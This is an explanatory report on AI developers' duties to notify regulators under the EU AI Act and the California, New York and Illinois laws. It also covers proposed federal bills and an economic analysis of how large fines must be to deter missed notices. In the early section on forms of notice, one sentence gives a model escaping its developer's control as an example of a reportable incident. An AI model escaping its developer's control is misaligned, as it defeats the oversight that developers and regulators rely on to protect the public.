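# Penalties for AI developers who fail to notify regulators

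## What must AI developers tell regulators, and what is the penalty for not doing so?

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell a regulator about a planned or completed act. Companies that want to merge have had one for decades. The duty is new for AI developers, and it covers either a large training run (the computation that produces a model) or the release of the finished model. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a guide to the American state rules, says the duty applies to only "a few companies" for now, though KPMG expects more by 2030.

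Governments ask developers to notify them because training runs are hard to detect from outside, and a regulator cannot test a model or ask how the company controls it without knowing the model exists. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to notify, while the European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales.

Laws and bills on AI use four forms of the duty to notify regulators. Notice before training requires a developer to report a training run that it plans or has just begun. Notice before release requires it to report a model by the day customers get it, or some weeks earlier. Incident reporting applies after something has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Approval is the strictest form, because the developer must apply for the regulator's permission before releasing the model.

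A duty to give notice may also carry a waiting period, during which the company cannot go ahead. (EU merger law calls this a standstill obligation.) A developer that doesn't notify the regulator avoids some paperwork and possibly the regulator's attention. If there is a 21-day waiting period, it can also start selling 21 days sooner.

### Training compute

Most of these laws determine which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 10^15 useful operations a second will perform 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The compute threshold above which a legal duty applies is 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act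 and 10^26 FLOP in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Legislators use compute as a rough stand-in for danger because a company knows its compute budget before the model exists, whereas nobody knows for sure what a model can do until it has been trained. The compute count is open to dispute, since developers keep working on a model after the main training run. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. It also requires a state department to review the definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check this.

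### The European Union

Of the European and American laws in force in December 2026, only the EU AI Act requires a developer to tell a regulator that a particular model has crossed or will cross a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models, once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under the consolidated wording of 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

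A developer that has reserved the machines for a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows before the first day that it will cross the threshold, so on a plain reading of Article 52 its two weeks to notify begin then. The European Commission's guidance for August 2026, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, similarly places the duty at the point when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Article 52 does not mention the start of training, however, and a developer that crosses the threshold by surprise has two weeks from the crossing.

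Article 52 contains no waiting period, so a developer can keep training a model after notifying and release it as soon as it is ready. The notice brings the model to the attention of the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these providers. The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission learns of a model that it was not notified about, it can place the model in the systemic-risk class itself.

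A developer that fails to notify must still meet the other obligations for that class of model. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), every company with a model above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market must meet the Act's safety requirements unless the AI Office grants a waiver. A developer that skips both the notice and the risk assessment has therefore committed two breaches. The requirements also include reporting serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

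Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its total worldwide turnover (yearly sales) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For smaller companies the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of a year's sales for a company with sales of €50 million.

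Article 101 covers failure to notify without mentioning it specifically, because it applies to any provider that "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation", including Article 52. Refusing an information request, giving misleading answers and denying the Commission access to a model are separate grounds for a fine. The Commission can impose any of these fines only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer that made a careful but wrong estimate might avoid one. The Commission must also weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

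The Act sets a maximum penalty and lists factors to consider, but it gives no starting figure for a late notice, no daily rate and no fixed discount for a developer that comes forward, so nobody can yet work out from the Act what a three-month delay would cost.

The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safety measures, impose fines, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It says it will start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those are not enough. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, does not directly change these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The article also raises a practical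 concern about resources. The research group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for the work and recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030.

### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell anyone about the run.

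Before or when it releases a model, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A "large" frontier developer, one with yearly revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The state therefore learns about the model at the same time as everyone else. A model used only in-house needs no transparency report, because the statute defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. For in-house use, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months.

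Only incident reports have a short deadline. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue under $500 million must also report incidents, but this section sets no fine if it doesn't. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a cut from an earlier maximum of $10 million among the changes to the bill.

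New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so as of December 2026 no developer can yet breach it. The legislature first set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version lowered these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the same report at release as California and also allows fines only for large developers. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

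Section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but no training run or model, so it does not give the state notice of planned training. The developer renews it only every two years or when the details change. For a missing statement the state can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. The general penalty of up to $1 million may also apply, since it covers any document the act requires a developer to transmit. KPMG's comparison table lists the disclosure statement as a feature of Illinois alone, but the New York statute requires one too.

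Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a close copy of the New York law, with the same 72-hour incident reports, the same maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million, and a disclosure statement that developers renew every year. The main addition is that, from 2028, developers must have a yearly audit by an independent third party. An auditor with access to the company might well notice an incident that the developer never reported, and neither of the other two states requires such an audit.

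| Law | Notice of a particular training run | Incident reports | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing the model will meet it | 2 to 15 days, for signatories of the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty: August 2025. Fines: August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | None | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
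| New York RAISE Act | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | As in New York | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |

The gap between European and state fines grows with the size of the company. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million state fine is 0.2% of revenue, and the European maximum is about fifteen times as high. At $10 billion, the same state fine is 0.01% of revenue, and the European maximum is 300 times as high. The state maximums apply per violation, so fines for several missed reports could add up. None of the three laws sets a daily fine for a late incident report or a late transparency report.

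### The federal position

An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and no binding federal duty has replaced it. A further executive order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article on the framework, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no notification law. It may still face other government action. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as de facto licensing.

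Several bills would create a binding duty, and Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act comes closest to a classic notice before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to register a frontier model and give its weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The penalty for not complying would be at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, or at least $36.5 million over a year. The enacted laws instead set maximum penalties. The bill defines a frontier model by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety, rather than by a compute threshold (U.S. Senate, 2026). That definition is closer to what legislators worry about, but it is harder for a developer to apply to a model it has not finished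 training.

An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make federal testing under the Department of Energy compulsory for the most powerful models, with even higher fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced a newer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that it would set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day and create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. At that rate, a single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million. Mills ties the penalty to breaches of the board's standards in general and mentions no notification duty, so it may not apply to a failure to notify.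 On the same day, Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June, would impose flat fines, as the states do. It would require developers to publish safety reports before release and report accidents to a Commerce Department centre, and would fine them $1 million for any violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

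Three other proposals lean towards requiring approval, or at least a power to stop a release. Hashim and colleagues compare them as of 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), already defined incidents more broadly than the states do, counting unauthorised access to a model's weights even if no one was harmed. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

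These proposals are still some way from becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The state laws are not entirely secure either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In December 2025, the White House issued an order targeting state AI laws it considers excessive. As of August 2026, KPMG thought it unclear whether anyone would use the order against California, New York or Illinois.

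### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, and had found the Office very cooperative until then. In the requests, the Office assumes that providers have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, and it asks providers in the systemic-risk class extra questions about their safety obligations. The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel, either of which could reveal an unreported model.

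Accounts of the date and the recipients differ. Mills gives 1 September and more than 30 companies, and MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* gives the same number of companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* may explain the difference, since it separates security questions to AI laboratories from copyright questions to more than 30 companies. The two dates could belong to these two sets of questions. Either way, refusing to answer is itself grounds for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

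No fine for a missed AI notice appears to have been made public anywhere by early December 2026. The European Commission had been able to impose such fines for four months, and it must give a company a hearing first. New York and Illinois had no AI notification law in force. California's had been in force for eleven months, but its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish a summary of the incident reports it receives until January 2027, and that summary will not show which reports developers failed to send.

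## How large must a fine be to make skipping notice unprofitable?

Even without past fines to learn from, economists can calculate a suitable amount from the developer's gain, the public's loss and the chance that the regulator finds out.

### What the developer gains and what the public loses

If the law has a waiting period, a developer that doesn't notify mainly gains time. It can start selling its model weeks before a competitor that obeys the law, and some of the customers it signs up in those weeks will stay. The gain is smaller if the developer could have filed while still finishing the model, because it would then have lost fewer days of sales, or none.

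The cost of the paperwork matters much less. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get round the EU AI Act, cites estimates that full compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. Those estimates are for projects far smaller than a frontier training run, and a notice is only a small part of compliance.

The EU has no waiting period, so a developer that skips notice there gains secrecy and freedom from scrutiny instead. It may save the cost of safety tests that the regulator would have requested, and it avoids questions that could lead to changes in the product. This gain is hard to quantify, and it is larger for a developer with something to hide. If the company has also skipped its risk assessment, a notice would lead the AI Office to that breach.

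A missing notice hurts nobody by itself, but it means the regulator can't test the model or ask for changes before release, so the public loses the chance to act before any harm occurs. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the most novel capabilities will probably appear first in the most advanced models, where society is least prepared for them. He lists government testing before release among the possible safeguards, but his own proposal relies on voluntary private certification.

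The American dispute over two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives some idea of the harm a dispute can do when it comes after a release. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions after reviewing its national security concerns. Anthropic had not broken a notification law, and earlier notice might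 not have prevented the dispute. But a dispute before release would not have cut off customers who already relied on the models.

### The basic rule

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) expresses this idea in simple formulas that apply to companies as well as people.

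Call the developer's gain from skipping notice G, the fine F and the detection probability p, meaning the chance that the regulator both finds the violation and penalises it. With probability 1 − p, the developer keeps G and pays nothing. With probability p, it keeps G but pays F. Its average result is

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF.

A developer that notifies gains nothing extra, so skipping notice pays whenever G is greater than pF. The quantity pF is the expected penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a 1-in-10 chance of conviction, which amounts to an expected punishment of $100. To take away the profit, the expected penalty must be greater than the gain, so

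F > G / p.

This assumes that the developer cares only about the average result. A company that dislikes risk would respond to a somewhat smaller fine.

The formula also leaves out losses other than the fine when a company is caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Indian data-protection fines and adds a reputational loss, L, so that a company complies if the cost of complying is less than p(F + L). In its example, complying costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is 10 million), the fine is 250 crore, the reputational loss is 100 crore and the probability, p, is 15%. Breaking the rule then costs 52.5 crore on average, about five times as much as complying. A probability of 3% would be enough to make the company comply.

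A waiting period for AI models changes this comparison because a developer that gives notice loses weeks of sales on top of its compliance costs. Customers may care less about a late notice than about leaked personal data. It is safer to assume that L is close to zero for a missed notice and set a fine large enough to deter on its own.

Economists often recommend a fine based on harm instead. Let H be the harm that a violation causes, or the average harm if nobody knows in advance whether an accident will happen. If the expected penalty equals the harm, then pF = H, and so

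F = H / p.

A company facing this fine breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses. Polinsky and Shavell trace the formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. They also add the regulator's cost of imposing the fine, since the violation caused that expense too.

### The two formulas applied to one developer

The example developer is an invented company with a turnover of $10 billion that has spent $500 million training a model. The law requires it to notify the regulator 30 days before release, but it releases the model without doing so. The 30 days of earlier sales are worth $150 million. The notice is 180 days late, and the chance of detection is 40%.

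For the expected penalty to exceed the developer's $150 million gain, the fine must be more than $150 million / 0.4 = $375 million. That amount is 3.75% of the company's turnover, more than the 3% that the EU AI Act allows.

The harm is harder to estimate. Suppose a 30-day review would have removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $50 billion. The expected harm of skipping the review is then $50 million. If the developer has a 0.4 chance of being fined, the fine is $50 million / 0.4 = $125 million. If the case cost the regulator $5 million, the fine would rise to $130 million.

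Both fines depend heavily on the detection probability:

| Detection probability | Fine needed to cancel a $150 million gain | Share of turnover | Fine needed to match $50 million of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $187.5 million | 1.9% | $62.5 million |
| 40% | $375 million | 3.75% | $125 million |
| 20% | $750 million | 7.5% | $250 million |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | 15% | $500 million |

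A regulator that doubles its detection rate can halve the fine and keep the same expected penalty. In practice, companies may respond more strongly to one change than the other, and evidence on deterrence is needed to tell whether they do.

### Should a developer be able to pay to skip notice?

The harm-based fine does not stop the example developer. The developer's expected penalty is 40% of $125 million, or $50 million, and it gains $150 million by skipping notice, so on average it comes out $100 million ahead. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it, the developer would pay $125 million and still be $25 million ahead.

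Economists can accept this result because they count the developer's gain as part of total welfare. In the example, the developer gains $150 million and the public bears an expected harm of $50 million, so society is $100 million better off. On this view the fine is a price, like a charge for pollution. Becker mentions a cartoon that made the same point, in which a police car carries a sign that gives the fine for each mile per hour over the limit and invites drivers to choose a speed they can afford.

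The first problem with this reasoning is that some customers who sign up during the 30 days would otherwise have bought a rival's model. Suppose rivals would have earned $100 million of the developer's $150 million gain. Society then gains only $50 million, which the expected harm cancels out. The rivals' loss also counts as harm, so H rises to $150 million and the harm-based fine becomes $375 million, the same as the fine based on gain. If the developer took more than $100 million from its rivals, the harm-based fine would be higher. The rivals may also have obeyed the law and waited, and if they keep losing customers this way, they have a reason to stop waiting.

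Stigler doubted that an offender's gain should count as a social benefit, asking what evidence there is that society values the satisfaction someone gets from murder or arson. His argument is weaker here, because selling a useful AI model early is a much milder offence and customers benefit from it. But a legislature that sets a 30-day wait has decided that the review is worth the delay. A company that can skip the wait by paying a fine replaces that decision with its own estimate of the risk. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that leaving out offenders' gains would justify more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence, and therefore higher fines.

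Some harms are also impossible to undo or to price. Becker accepts that no payment could make up for certain crimes, and says that fines alone are not enough if the harm is greater than the offender's resources. A $50 billion accident would cost five times the example developer's yearly sales, so the company could never pay for it afterwards. The penalty therefore has to influence the company while it is deciding whether to notify.

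The estimate of harm is also fragile. If the review removed a 3-in-1,000 chance of the accident, the expected harm would be $150 million and the two formulas would again give $375 million. At 1 in 100, the harm-based fine would be $1.25 billion. Nobody can reliably tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 3-in-1,000 chance for a kind of accident that has never happened, but that difference determines whether the fine deters the company.

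The gain is easier to estimate because it shows up in the company's accounts. But Polinsky and Shavell (1993) point out in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that when a fine is based on the gain, a slight underestimate removes the deterrent completely. If an act brings in $1,000 and the authority assesses the gain at $950, the offender profits by $50 however great the harm. Likewise, if the regulator puts the example developer's gain at $140 million, the fine is $350 million, the expected penalty is $140 million, and the expected profit from skipping notice is $10 million.

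They illustrate this with one million imaginary people whose gains and harms are each spread evenly between $1 and $100. With errors of up to $1 in measuring each, total welfare falls by 32% under gain-based fines and by less than 1% under harm-based fines. With errors of up to $25 in measuring the harm, the loss is 4% under harm-based fines, compared with 35% under gain-based fines.

That result depends on whether the authority can estimate harm reasonably well, and an estimate for an AI accident could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A regulator can also guard against underestimating the gain by adding a margin. If it estimated the gain at $140 million and added 50%, it would fine the company $525 million, well above the $375 million needed.

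Setting the fine above the minimum needed to deter does little damage, because a developer that files on time pays nothing. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell make a similar point about rules that penalise only those who fall short of a standard. If the standard is right and the authority makes no mistakes, a fine larger than the harm still leads to the right behaviour. The law can let the regulator shorten the wait at the request of the rare developer that has a good reason to release early. The regulator then hears the reason before the release, which it would not if the developer skipped notice and paid the fine.

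For a missed notice, therefore, the gain-based figure is a better minimum than the harm-based one. The harm estimate is still useful for raising the fine when a model looks unusually dangerous. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a study of data-protection law, observes that a €1 million fine does not worry a firm with billions in profit. It also cites an environmental lawyer's warning that a fine that is too low can teach a polluter the wrong lesson. Similarly, a developer that paid $125 million and still came out ahead would learn to skip the next notice as well.

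### After the deadline has passed

The formulas so far cover only the choice of whether to notify on time. A developer that has missed the deadline can still file late or stay silent, and if the regulator asks questions, it can answer honestly or lie. Marginal deterrence is the incentive for a company that has already broken a rule not to do something worse.

Stigler explained that penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000, and if the penalty for a minor assault is death, the attacker loses nothing more by committing murder. Stigler's list of American economic statutes shows that lawmakers had seldom thought about this. Most of the statutes set a fixed maximum, such as $5,000 and six months in prison for false advertising of food or drugs. A few charged by quantity, such as $1 per barrel for exporting apples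 in the wrong barrels.

A flat fine has an even worse effect on late notices. Suppose the law charges the example developer $375 million however late the notice is. If the developer files a week late, it pays the full amount for certain. If it stays silent, it has a 40% chance of paying it, which averages $150 million. Filing late therefore costs $225 million more than staying silent. State laws with one maximum per violation have the same problem on a smaller scale, unless the attorney general chooses to ask for less.

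The flat fine also makes lying attractive. Suppose that a false answer to the regulator cuts the detection probability from 40% to 20%. If the fine stays at $375 million, the lie reduces the expected penalty from $150 million to $75 million. To remove that advantage, the total fine for a missed notice and a lie must be at least $750 million, double the fine for a missed notice alone. In general, if a lie divides the chance of detection by some factor, the fine must be multiplied by at least the same factor. The EU AI Act treats misleading answers as a separate ground for a fine, but it sets no higher maximum for them.

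A daily penalty gives the developer a reason to file. At about $2.08 million a day, the total reaches $375 million after 180 days. A developer that files on day 10 pays about $21 million, compared with an expected $150 million if it stays silent for all 180 days.

However, that rate is too low to make the developer wait. The developer could file on the day it releases the model, 30 days late, and pay $62.5 million for a head start worth $150 million. The daily rate must be at least as high as the gain from skipping each day of the waiting period, which is $150 million / 30 = $5 million.

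At $5 million a day, filing on release day costs $150 million, which cancels the gain. A developer that stays silent for 180 days is fined $900 million if the regulator finds the violation, or $360 million on average. Filing costs less than silence until day 72, when both cost $360 million. In general, a developer does better to file if the days already missed are fewer than p times the number of days it would otherwise stay silent.

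After day 72, the daily penalty discourages filing, because a company that files would have to pay the whole accumulated sum for certain. Reducing the penalty for developers that come forward can address this. A cap on the total causes a related problem, since a company that has reached the cap pays nothing more for staying silent another month.

Polinsky and Shavell show that marginal deterrence, which relies on lower penalties for lesser offences, may require the fine for the smaller offence to be so low that it deters too few people from committing it. In the mathematical paper *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) conclude that for less harmful acts the penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For AI notices, that would support a grace period of a day or two, provided that the developer had not yet released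 the model. If companies could sell during the grace period, they would treat it as a shorter wait.

### The case against very large fines

The formula F > G / p gives the minimum fine, but a legislature could set a much higher one to save on enforcement. A 4% chance of a $3.75 billion fine has the same expected penalty as a 40% chance of a $375 million fine, and it takes far fewer investigators. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in the simplest model, the best fine is therefore as large as the offender can pay.

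Mistakes by the regulator do not overturn that conclusion by themselves, but Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine can be much lower if people also dislike risk, because those who obey the law then face the risk of a wrongful fine. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models audits of people who may be gaming a decision system and includes the harm to those the auditor wrongly accuses. If that harm grows faster than the penalty, the best penalty can be below the maximum. If it grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much a cheat stands to gain, and the auditor should respond to larger gains with more audits. By that logic, if the value of skipping notice doubled to $300 million, the regulator should keep the fine at $375 million and raise the detection probability from 40% to 80%.

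Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because a company that might be fined even if it notifies has less reason to notify. Polinsky and Shavell's formula for errors implies that the fine must exceed G / (p − w), where w is the chance that the regulator wrongly fines a company that did notify. With a 5% chance of a wrongful fine, the minimum for the example developer rises from $375 million to $150 million / 0.35, or about $429 million. Raising the fine to make up for mistakes also makes each mistake more unfair, so it is better to reduce the mistakes.

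Companies that fear a huge fine may send notices that the law doesn't require. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people take excessive precautions if they might mistakenly appear to be at fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that the law covers its model. With a $375 million fine and a 40% chance of detection, staying silent costs it $15 million on average, so it will file if a notice means only paperwork. This is a small problem as long as few companies train models near the threshold and the form is short, and a regulator would rather read a few unnecessary notices than miss an important one.

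If a 30-day wait cost the same developer $150 million, it would not file, because the wait would cost ten times as much as the expected penalty. Uncertainty about whether the law covers a model would then lead to too few notices, and a fine large enough to change that would punish companies that made a reasonable guess. In both situations, a quick official answer on whether the law applies would help more than a bigger fine.

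A large fine might lead a developer to withdraw its models from a country or state. But a developer that intends to notify risks only a mistaken fine. A 1% chance of wrongly paying $375 million costs $3.75 million on average, which is very little for a company with $10 billion in sales unless the jurisdiction is a tiny part of its market. Withdrawal is more likely where a small jurisdiction bases its fines on worldwide turnover. A small state could reduce that risk by basing the fine on the developer's gain from releasing early there, but that fine might be too small to influence a worldwide launch.

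Smaller companies could be in a harder position. Ball warns that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models as the technology advances, eventually including those of firms that may be unable to comply. A gain-based fine suits small firms better than a fixed minimum, because they usually gain less from an early release. But a start-up that has spent all its investors' money on a training run may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay even a gain-based fine, so raising the amount would not deter it.

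Companies can also arrange their work so that the duty to notify doesn't apply, for example by stopping a training run just below the compute threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs push firms to avoid as many of the EU Act's requirements as they can, while heavy penalties push them to keep to its letter. The result is "avoision", conduct in the grey area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A larger fine gives firms more reason to look for gaps in the law. Legislators have to close those gaps in the definitions, as California did by counting later fine-tuning toward the compute total.

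A heavy fine might delay a valuable model or stop a company from training it. During the regulator's 30-day review, a new model could help researchers or hospitals, and the $150 million gain in the example partly measures what customers would pay for that help. But the waiting period causes the delay. If lawmakers think 30 days harms the public too much, they can shorten the wait for every developer, whereas a low fine shortens it only for companies willing to break the rule.

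Very large fines may also be harder to impose. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that juries are less willing to convict when the punishment is severe, and that offenders facing higher penalties try harder to avoid detection. Either response lowers p. If doubling the fine to $750 million led the example developer to hide its training run better, cutting the detection probability from 40% to 20%, the expected penalty would still be $150 million, and the regulator would know less about the model.

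## Does the size of the fine matter more than the chance of being caught?

The formula F = G / p sets the fine (F) at the developer's gain from not notifying (G) divided by the chance of detection (p), so doubling the fine deters a developer as much as doubling the chance of detection. Most research on real offenders finds that the chance of being caught matters more. But those studies mainly cover people who risk prison, and a company with $10 billion in sales may respond differently.

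### Evidence from ordinary crime

Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013) reviewed studies of police, prison and the death penalty. Changes in police presence consistently affected crime, whether cities hired more officers or deployed them differently. Making long prison sentences even longer had a modest effect at most.

In a later essay also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin relies on five prison studies. He sets aside research that compares crime rates with imprisonment rates, because crime also affects how many people go to prison and nobody can separate the two effects. Florida teenagers did not noticeably offend less on turning 18, when adult penalties start to apply. In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points once they reached adult age, but there was no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour. Longer federal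 sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did have some effect. People with two serious convictions, who faced a very long sentence for a third, had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people with one. And people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short but near-certain stay in jail.

Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters very little, and that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. He argues this is partly because people who are arrested can lose their standing with family and employers whatever the sentence.

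Nagin's conclusion is about getting caught, which is only part of p, the chance of being fined. Suppose a regulator finds half of all missed notices and fines the developer in 80% of those cases, so that p is 40%. Raising either figure by a tenth, to 55% or 88%, would raise p to 44%, so in theory both changes have the same effect. But if companies behave like Nagin's offenders, the regulator would deter more of them by finding more missed notices than by fining more of the developers it catches.

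The speed of punishment may matter too. NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Delay also makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $375 million fine paid three years late costs it only about $282 million in today's terms. To make up for the delay, the regulator would have to charge about $499 million or add interest.

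### Evidence from companies

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how legal measures affect lawbreaking by companies. Some studies used official records, and others asked people how they would act in an imaginary case. The reviewers grouped the measures by type, such as new laws, punitive sanctions, and regulatory policy (which includes inspections and agency budgets), and averaged the results for each.

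Punitive sanctions had little measurable effect. Across ten results for companies, the average correlation between sanctions and obeying the law was 0.083, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is too small to distinguish from chance. The average correlation was higher in studies that combined several kinds of measure, at 0.114 across six results for companies, but this accounts for only about 1% of the differences in offending between companies. For regulatory policy, eight comparisons between groups of companies showed a clear fall in offending, but eighteen correlations showed no significant effect.

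Of the 25 averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, and only four were statistically significant. More careful studies also tended to find weaker effects. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), a follow-up that used 80 results from 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only single strategy with a significant deterrent effect. This fits Nagin's conclusion, since inspections and bigger agency budgets raise the chance of getting caught, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for street crime.

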